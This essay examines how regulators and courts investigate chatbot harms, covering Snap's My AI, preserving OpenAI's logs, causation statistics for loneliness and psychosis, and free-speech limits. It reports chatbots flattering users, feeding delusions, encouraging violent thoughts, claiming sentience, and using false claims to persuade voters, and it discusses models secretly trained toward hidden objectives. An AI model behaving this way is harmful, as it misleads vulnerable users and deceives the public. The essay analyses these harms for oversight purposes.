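- It told a 15-year-old's account, "I'm safe to use".
- Restarting the app let a user reach My AI without accepting its safety disclaimer.

Utah blacked out so much of the first public version of its lawsuit against Snap that some paragraphs were blank. It later released most of the text. According to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing “reckless” AI rollout*, senior engineering managers at Snap had called the launch of My AI "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees had warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Utah chose these quotations to support its case, and no court has yet ruled on what they prove.

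Still, they show the value of internal messages. Utah received its first records while the ICO was deciding whether to believe Snap's explanation. Snap had told the ICO that its risk assessment process was "careful, thorough and rigorous", and engineers' complaints about a rushed launch would have been relevant to that claim. The ICO had mainly requested the assessments and their supporting documents. A formal assessment contains what a company was willing to put on record, which may differ from what its engineers told each other.

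The ICO got the clearest changes, and did so within a year, by threatening to halt the service. Utah published far more about what My AI told children and what Snap's staff thought, but it sued more than two years after the launch, and no order to change My AI appears to have followed so far. The FTC's referral produced neither a public account nor a visible change.

The public evidence has also been slow to improve. West Virginia sued Snap on November 5, 2026, more than three years after My AI launched. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state's complaint still draws on tests that *The Washington Post* reported in 2023, in which My AI advised a tester posing as a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana.

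### Preserving logs and protecting users

Investigators want companies to keep logs, but users who delete a conversation expect it to disappear. These interests conflicted in the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The *Times* and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence in news outlets' lawsuit against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep output that it would otherwise delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The order covered people on its free plan and several paid plans, almost none of whom were connected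 to the case. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy promises.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. That exception protects European users, but it also makes their deleted chats less likely to be available if a European regulator needs them later.

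The second dispute was over which logs OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where staff can search them only by details such as the date. Finding every mention of the *Times* would have meant decompressing billions of chats. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million chats would take about 12 weeks and preparing 120 million would take about 36.

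The publishers themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million, were likely to be relevant. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only those. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. Conversations that contained none of the publishers' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair.

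District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026, about 20 months after the publishers first asked for logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use the material. OpenAI has since complied, and says it also limits the publishers' ability to copy and print chats that aren't directly relevant (OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*).

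Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, told Bloomberg Government in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place. That's a fair criticism of OpenAI, and the sale of Character.AI's logs shows what can happen to conversations that a company keeps. But shorter retention would destroy evidence. Parents who first learn about a chatbot two months after their child's death might find that any chats the child deleted are gone.

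This conflict would be greater in a case about psychological harm. Investigators can search for chats that mention a newspaper, but they can't reliably identify emotional dependence by keyword. They would therefore have more reason than the publishers did to demand a whole sample. Users would also have more reason to object, because the relevant chats are among the most intimate.

A sample of separate conversations also breaks up each person's history, and removing identifying details might also remove the user's age.

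Keeping fewer logs but securing them sooner would probably be better. A company could preserve the full history of any account that draws a serious complaint or that its own systems flag for a risk of self-harm, plus a small anonymous sample to measure how common a problem is. This would miss harms that nobody noticed. A regulator would also have to check that the company's flags work, since otherwise a company with poor detection would keep the least evidence.

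### Why an old model may be impossible to test again

A log preserves the words but not the system that produced them. My AI is a good example because two companies' systems contribute to each reply. According to the ICO, a message goes through these steps:

1. Snap sends the user's message to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier messages, whether their stated age is 13 to 17 and, if they share their location, their city.
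2. Snap adds its own rules for how My AI should respond.
3. OpenAI's model writes a reply.
4. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms and replaces it with an error message if it finds one.

Some sensitive messages instead trigger approved information and self-help resources. A change to any of these parts can change what a child reads. To reproduce a conversation from 2023, an investigator would need Snap's rules and filters from that day, the stored information about the user and the exact version of OpenAI's model. Snap may be unable to supply the model, so the investigator might have to demand it separately from OpenAI.

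Companies also update models often, sometimes without changing the name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, then withdrew it within days. An expert in the injury suits over GPT-4o who tested a later version might get much more careful answers, which would prove little about what the users in those cases read.

Even a company that wants to help may have deleted an old version of its AI system or no longer have the software needed to run it. Utah's testers could use only the version of My AI available at the time. Their results suggest that problems persisted well after the launch, but can't show how My AI would have answered the same questions in its first weeks.

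Preserving the model raises fewer privacy concerns than preserving everyone's chats, although a model can memorize some personal information from its training data. Regulators could therefore demand a working copy of the model and its instructions as soon as they open a case, before they settle the harder dispute over chats.

### Staff, budgets and outside help

Utah's tests required little more than phones and patience. Rerunning an old model thousands of times, or analyzing 20 million chats, takes engineers and statisticians. The regulators' published totals are only a rough guide to whether they have enough of them:

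- The FTC had a budget of about $426 million in the 2024 fiscal year, which also paid for its competition work. It set up an Office of Technology in 2023.
- Ofcom has several hundred people working on online safety.
- The ICO has roughly 1,000 staff for all of its work on data protection and freedom of information.
- Australia's government set eSafety's core funding at A$42.5 million a year in 2023.
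- The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts.

These figures suggest that eSafety, on a small fraction of the FTC's budget, got answers from the providers of four companion apps, probably because it asked narrow questions and had a clear power to demand them. The figures don't measure how many people could test a language model without help.

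Money doesn't guarantee that an investigator will understand a company's systems either. In July 2026 the news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. They said an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The accusations are unproven, but if they are true, well-funded plaintiffs with experienced lawyers spent two years negotiating over a technical obstacle that was smaller than OpenAI claimed. A regulator with a few engineers might have been misled for just as long, unless it could inspect the systems or question the people who ran them.

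Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. Ofcom can require a company to pay for a report by a skilled person whom Ofcom appoints or approves. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and a scientific panel advises it. In US lawsuits, both sides hire their own experts. OpenAI, for example, relied on the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick to argue that 20 million chats were a statistically valid sample. Such experts can explain the evidence well, but a judge then has to choose between specialists paid by opposing sides.

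The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study serious risks, but the rule doesn't cover most companion apps. Journalists and academics can test any public chatbot without permission, as the *Post* did with My AI. They usually can't see the hidden instructions, the discarded safety tests or how many users got a similar answer, so they need a regulator to give them access to this information.

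### What would show that an agency can do this unaided

An agency would have to complete a case without depending on the company's explanation or a newspaper's tests. Its staff would secure the model and its instructions soon after the first complaint, reproduce the harmful replies, and estimate from logs how many users received similar ones. They would then identify which part of the system caused the replies, test whether the company's fix had worked, and publish their method in enough detail for outside researchers to find mistakes. None of the My AI investigations has done all of this in public.

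An agency could also practice on a test case. Outside engineers could secretly add a fault to a chatbot, such as a tendency to discourage lonely users from seeing friends, and give the agency the model, a set of logs and some internal documents. Because the engineers would know the fault, they could measure whether the agency's staff found it, how long they took and how many other features they wrongly blamed. If the staff missed the fault, the agency would know which experts to hire before a real investigation.

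## Whether harm to a mind or an election can be proved

An investigator who has every chat log and internal message still has to work out whether the chatbot made anyone worse off. That can involve general causation (for example, whether chatbots can cause delusions), specific causation (whether a particular chatbot caused a particular user's delusions) or both.

Studies of groups mostly help with general causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual that US judges consult on scientific evidence, uses smoking as an example. In the 1950s, researchers found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 10 times the rate of nonsmokers. That finding helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it could not show what caused an individual smoker's tumor. Using group studies to decide an individual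 case is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", according to the chapter, although courts often do it. A new edition of the manual came out on December 31, 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on a legal blog critical of plaintiffs' lawyers, points out that the new epidemiology chapter carries over a lot of the old one.

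### How much proof each law requires

| Type of case | What someone has to show about harm | Is evidence about users in general enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury lawsuit | The product can cause this kind of injury and did cause this person's | Seldom on its own |
| FTC unfairness case | The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury | Yes, if the injury is substantial |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | The practice changed a decision and caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | Probably |
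| GDPR breach | Nothing | Not needed |
| GDPR compensation claim | The breach caused this person damage, which can include distress | No |

The same study could therefore be enough for a regulator but useless to a family. Its usefulness also depends on what it measured. A finding of loneliness would do little to support an unfairness case, given the FTC's 1980 statement on emotional harm, but a finding of severe loneliness could support a case under Article 5 of the AI Act.

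Courts and scientists use probabilities that measure different things, though lawyers often assume that science simply sets a higher bar. *Too Many Probabilities* (Barnes, 2001) explains that they assume this because a civil court accepts a cause that is more than 50 percent likely, while a scientist wants less than a 5 percent probability that chance alone would produce such a result. A study can pass the 5 percent test with strong evidence that chatbots add a tiny risk, even though a risk that small means the chatbot probably didn't cause any particular user's illness.

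### Loneliness and dependence

If researchers believe something is harmful, they can't ethically expose people to it. But they can ask people to talk with a chatbot for a few minutes a day, which seems safe enough, or ask existing users to stop.

OpenAI and MIT researchers took the first approach. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) with three types of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

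People who chatted longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and less social at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and loneliness may have led some to chat more, so the trial doesn't show that chatting longer caused the loneliness. Across all nine groups, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly. Since every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other explanations for these declines, such as holidays or the season.

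The comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are less clear. Fang and colleagues found slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is a weakness because people assigned to voice chatted for longer, and adjusting for something the assignment itself changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. The abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, another version of the study, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants also chatted for only about five minutes a day on average, compared with two hours for Character.AI's users.

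The best evidence that chatbot use can cause loneliness is newer and takes the second approach. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person and was still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

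The researchers chose at random who would stop for two weeks, so existing differences between users are unlikely to explain the result. But there are other reasons for caution. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, notes that the researchers planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, a significant result is likely to be an overestimate. The researchers also departed from their registered plan for the main analysis, although the planned method gave similar estimates. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and they rated their own loneliness.

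About 84 percent of the study's participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so the study is better evidence about people who ask a chatbot for help rather than asking a colleague than about people who treat one as a partner.

Evidence on companion apps is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who chatted with Replika with others who played word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among its 183 participants after 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. A trial that small could easily miss an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

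*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots became more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later.

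Averages may also hide harm to the people most at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. The study analyzed conversations from more than 1,000 Character.AI users, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). Regulators worry most about these users, but people whose lives were already going badly may have been more likely to confide in a chatbot.

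### Delusions and suicidal thoughts

A trial with 981 people can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, because such crises are too rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of this size would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week.

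OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

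OpenAI's count of 1.2 million is alarming, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT distressed any of these people. An investigator would need to know how many of ChatGPT's users would have been in a suicidal crisis that week without it. The count would be the same whether ChatGPT had added 200,000 crises to a baseline of 1 million or prevented 200,000 out of 1.4 million.

OpenAI's count of users in distress is uncertain. The company accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and even a very accurate detector for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The detector will also miss people who never mention their distress to the chatbot. OpenAI reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, but that figure measures what the chatbot wrote, not whether users felt better.

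Hospital records at least contain diagnoses. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical center and identified 28, or 0.013 percent, whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to set off symptoms in someone who had been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness.

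The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could find a case only if a clinician had noted the patient's use of AI. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. But chatbots also became more popular in that period, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say their study design can't establish causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reaches the same conclusion about the existing reports of chatbots and psychosis.

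A few illnesses have only one possible cause. Asbestosis, for example, comes only from asbestos. Tortini explains that lawyers call these signature diseases. A delusion about AI is not a signature of chatbot use in this sense. Bergson and colleagues found another 28 patients who had worked AI into their delusions with no record of having used a chatbot.

### From a higher risk to one person's injury

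Even a well-established risk may not be enough for a family to win in court. Suppose researchers compare 10,000 people who use a companion chatbot with 10,000 otherwise similar people who don't. Over a year, 100 of the nonusers and 130 of the users have a serious depressive episode. The risk ratio, R, is 130 divided by 100, or 1.3.

About 100 of the users' episodes would have happened anyway. The chatbot is responsible for the other 30, which is 23 percent of the 130. The general formula is:

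share of users' cases due to use = (R − 1) / R

| Risk ratio (R) | Share of users' cases due to use |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |

A family that sues over one of the 130 episodes has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused it. If statistics are the only evidence, the probability that the chatbot caused the episode is 23 percent, and the family would lose. Every other family would lose for the same reason, although the chatbot harmed 30 people. With 10 million users, the chatbot would cause 30,000 extra episodes a year, and no family could win on the statistics alone.

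When the risk ratio, R, is 2, the probability that the exposure caused a particular plaintiff's harm is exactly 50 percent. Green and colleagues explain that this is why some courts let a jury infer specific causation from group studies if the ratio is above 2. Some courts treat 2 as a minimum, while others accept a lower ratio if the plaintiff has further evidence.

Zhao and colleagues found an effect well below that level. Suppose a court defined severe loneliness as being at least as lonely as the loneliest 10 percent of nonusers. If loneliness follows a bell curve and AI use raises every user's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, about 12 percent of users would be severely lonely. R would be about 1.2, and AI use would account for only about 16 percent of the severely lonely users.

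The formula also depends on several assumptions. The most basic is that the higher risk really comes from the chatbot and not from some other difference between users and nonusers. Green and colleagues discuss others that could matter a great deal for chatbots:

- **The plaintiff resembles the people in the study.** An average risk ratio of 1.5 could combine a ratio of 5 for a vulnerable tenth of users with 1.1 for everyone else. The chatbot would then be responsible for 80 percent of cases in the vulnerable group and 9 percent in the rest, if both groups started with the same risk. A teenager with a history of depression might belong to the vulnerable group, but the family would need a study of such teenagers to show it.
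- **The product doesn't protect anyone.** Suppose the chatbot comforted 20 users who would otherwise have become depressed and caused 50 new episodes. The total would still be 130, but the chatbot would be responsible for 38 percent of them instead of 23 percent.
- **The product doesn't just bring an illness forward.** If the chatbot made some episodes happen earlier than they otherwise would have, the formula understates how often it played a part.

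Regulators can avoid much of this problem, because they don't have to say which 30 people the chatbot harmed. They would still need a reliable estimate of R, and no study has yet produced one for chatbots and suicide or psychosis.

### What one conversation can prove

Families' lawyers can reply that they have the conversation itself, so they don't have to rely on averages. Most courts don't insist on epidemiological studies. In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi*, a US appeals court allowed an expert to testify about the cause of a worker's illness even though no such studies existed. The expert had ruled out other known causes, and the worker's symptoms had eased when he was away from the suspected substance and returned when he was exposed again.

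A chat log can support similar reasoning. Suppose a man's messages are ordinary for six months, and then the chatbot tells him that he has made a world-changing discovery. He doubts it, but the chatbot insists, and within three weeks he has stopped sleeping and quit his job. The belief fades after his family closes his account and returns when he opens a new one. A jury could reasonably find that the chatbot caused his delusion, even if the average risk ratio across users were only 1.3.

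The log shows the order of events, including who first raised an idea and whether the user was already unwell. That could help in *Raine*. OpenAI says the boy's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, but the log might show whether they became more frequent or more specific while he used it. In *Garcia*, the last exchange came shortly before the boy's death, which makes a connection more plausible but doesn't prove it.

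Real cases are often less clear than the imaginary one. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not been sleeping at all, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes too.

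For *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had excerpts from a patient's chats. The chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had induced his manic psychosis. Shah and Morrin considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. A company could still be liable in such a case if a jury considered its chatbot a substantial cause.

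Experts also need some basis for saying that chatbots can cause delusions at all. Ruling out other causes isn't enough if nobody has shown that the remaining one can produce the injury. Collections of chat logs help show this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

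These patterns suggest how a chatbot could feed a delusion. But the researchers looked for people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and didn't compare them with ordinary users. If sycophancy is just as common in harmless conversations, it can't by itself explain why these 19 people were harmed.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current models would continue the conversation histories of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The models still showed behaviors associated with such spirals. This can't prove what happened to any of the 18, but it could help a regulator show that a chatbot on the market today is likely to cause harm.

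### Experiments on political persuasion

The evidence that chatbots can change political opinions is better than the evidence that they can cause psychosis, because researchers can safely assign thousands of people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. Two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots appeared in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, the model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually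 find for video ads.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, instead of about candidates. Every tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

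This settles general causation for opinions, because it shows that a chatbot told to persuade people can change their minds. Whether that is a harm depends on how the chatbot persuades them, since honest arguments change people's minds too. Some of the persuasion relied on false claims, which makes a stronger case for harm. Vargiu and Nai say inaccuracy was a particular problem when the models supported right-wing positions.

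The experiments may not predict what happens in a real campaign. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They also agreed to have the conversation, while many voters would close the chat or never open it. But a voter who asks an ordinary assistant for advice may be less guarded than the participants were. No published field study appears to have measured how chatbots affected votes in the 2026 midterms.

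### Why a changed vote is harder to trace than a false deadline

Suppose 100,000 people, evenly split between two candidates, ask a chatbot about an election. The chatbot quietly favors one candidate and changes the votes of 2,000 people. That candidate gets 52,000 of their votes instead of 50,000 and wins a close race.

Here R is 52,000 divided by 50,000, or 1.04, so the chatbot is responsible for less than 4 percent of the votes these users cast for the candidate it favored. Those votes decided the election, but an investigator couldn't identify one voter whose mind the chatbot had probably changed. The ballot is secret, and people may not know what persuaded them. Campaign ads, news and friends also influenced the same voters.

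To detect the overall effect, an investigator would need a comparable group that didn't use the chatbot or used a neutral version. The company might have such a group if it happened to be testing two versions on randomly chosen users before the election. Even then, the investigator would have to rely on surveys to learn how people voted.

A false statement about voting leaves much better evidence. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline, officials can compare its answer with the law, and the company's logs can show how many people received it. This can justify a correction or a warning without evidence about turnout. The FCC fined the man behind the New Hampshire robocalls without needing such evidence.

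Investigators can sometimes trace the effect too. US election offices record who voted, though not how they voted. With access to these records and the chatbot's logs, and with strict privacy protections, an investigator could check whether people who were told the wrong deadline voted less often than similar people who were told the right one. Some people given the wrong deadline would not have voted anyway, so the comparison would again give only an average. But the evidence in an individual case can be very strong. If a voter asked for the deadline, was told the wrong date and sent in a registration form on that date, the log and the rejected form would show almost exactly how the chatbot kept that person from voting.

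## Whether government should judge what chatbots say

Skeptics in the United States object to officials judging what a chatbot says, even when an investigator can prove that it misled someone. They argue that investigating a chatbot's responses means investigating speech, and that the officials in charge answer to politicians who have a stake in what chatbots tell voters.

### The free-speech objection

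The legal argument starts with two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It gave games the same First Amendment protection as books, even though what appears on screen depends on the player's actions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Court said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and how to arrange them, and that the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers skewed.

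Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, apply both decisions to chatbots. A chatbot responds to its user as a game does, and its developer decides what it should and shouldn't say. After a model has learned patterns from text, developers train it further to answer questions and to make some replies more likely than others. People choose which replies to favor, so there is no neutral version of the model that an agency could order a company to restore. The groups add that users have their own right to receive the answers, including answers the government considers false.

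They ask readers to imagine a federal agency overseeing newspapers in the same way. If a newspaper promised the truth but followed an undisclosed agenda, the agency would make it change its editing or print a prominent warning. The FTC turned down a similar job in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", as Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). The agency's chairman at the time said that the First Amendment leaves the evaluation of news to "the American people, not a government agency".

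The Supreme Court has not decided whether any of this applies to AI. The lawyer Sayyed (2026) points out that *Moody* left the question open in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in *Moody* whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove. The judge in *Garcia* was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech.

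In March 2026, the Supreme Court gave skeptics of regulating chatbot speech a useful precedent in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about talk therapy. It held that rules favoring one viewpoint are presumptively unconstitutional, even when they apply to a licensed professional talking to one client. If courts treat chatbot output as speech, a state that told therapy chatbots which views to express would probably face the same test. But the Court also repeated that fraud is one of the few traditional exceptions, so cases about false claims may still be possible.

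### ITIF's alternative

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a need for chatbot rules for children, so the dispute is over which rules to adopt. Ambrose proposes that Congress require phones and computers to offer a "child flag" that parents could turn on when setting up the device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is on. Parents would set a child's age once per device, and chatbot companies wouldn't have to collect identity documents from everyone.

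Ambrose also favors:

- controls that let parents set time limits, privacy settings and content filters
- rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- clear standards for AI that offers licensed professional services
- disclosure of paid content, and more research

Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, bans for minors and government-imposed time limits. The report also warns against "scapegoating" sycophancy and promoting a story about addiction.

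This plan would involve officials in far fewer decisions about speech, but it relies on parents knowing what to control. Sewell Setzer's parents didn't realize what he was doing on Character.AI, and a flag might not have blocked the app because its age rating was so low. The plan also does little for adults, whom it isn't meant to protect. An investigator would still have to check that the parental controls work.

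### What officials can examine without judging opinions

Critics of government speech policing still accept many kinds of investigation into AI companies. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say the FTC has ample authority over these companies' data practices, security claims, billing and marketing. The ACLU (2026) welcomes cases about false advertising and manipulative design. It also distinguishes models that produce speech from models that make decisions, such as whom to hire, and says the government can regulate those decisions as conduct.

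Some questions that an investigator might ask therefore raise much less of a free-speech problem than others:

| Question | What officials have to judge |
|---|---|
| Did the age check work as advertised? | Whether a claim about the product was true |
| Did staff know that flattery harmed some users? | What the company knew and did |
| Did the chatbot give the correct registration deadline? | Whether an answer matches the law |
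| Did it encourage a suicidal user to self-harm? | The words themselves, and the danger they created |
| Are its answers about immigration slanted? | Political opinions |

Courts have given some support to regulating design. In March 2026 a federal appeals court partly reversed a ruling that had blocked California's internet safety law for children. According to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026), the judges found that NetChoice, a tech industry trade group, had not shown on the evidence so far that it would probably defeat the law's requirement to estimate users' ages. The group could still win later.

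The reply is less convincing for sycophancy, because a design that flatters users does so through words. Still, investigators can read words as evidence without penalizing the opinions they express. If a company promises that its chatbot directs suicidal users to help, investigators have to read what the chatbot tells those users to find out whether it does, but they don't have to take a position on anything that people reasonably disagree about.

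### The FTC's draft on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that tests this distinction. The draft, which commissioners approved 2–0, concerns companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. The FTC (2026) said it followed Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump told the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The order was part of Trump's campaign to override state AI laws.

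PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies tell consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. The FTC's examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
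2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on it for medical, financial and personal advice. The FTC cites a figure that over 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking.
3. A company that trains its model to pursue a different, undisclosed objective may therefore deceive them. In the FTC's main example, developers train a model to correct what they consider "historical injustices" in the facts.
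4. The company's motive doesn't matter, so obeying a state law is no defense.
5. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective clearly and prominently. A line in the terms of service isn't enough.

Ordinary hallucinations, meaning errors that come from a model's technical limits, fall outside the policy.

Consumers have a real problem if a company sells a chatbot as an honest adviser while secretly training it to promote a cause, because they can't easily discover this. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the draft, agrees that people deserve to know when a system's aims differ materially from those they expect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). The FTC does not propose to ban any viewpoint,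 since a company can keep its aims if it discloses them.

The FTC took comments until July 31 on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it published in the Federal Register. No final version appears to exist as of early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

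### Colorado's AI law

In its draft, the FTC cites Colorado's AI law as one that could push companies into deception. The law is meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people. The FTC argues that a developer might distort accurate results to avoid liability for uneven outcomes between groups, while still advertising the system as accurate. The agency says federal law overrides a state law where it forces a company to deceive people.

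Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's original law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. A federal court then barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law or any amended version until the state finished writing its rules and the court ruled on the challenge. In May, legislators replaced the law with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the FTC says the new version raises many of the same concerns.

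The ACLU replies that a ban on discriminatory hiring regulates conduct, so it doesn't restrict truthful speech. It also doubts that reasonable consumers expect AI systems to break discrimination law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that removing bias makes systems more accurate. That is often true when old data reflects past discrimination, as when LinkedIn's software favored men because they applied for jobs more aggressively, regardless of their qualifications. But equalizing results between groups can make some predictions worse, so the FTC's worry has some basis.

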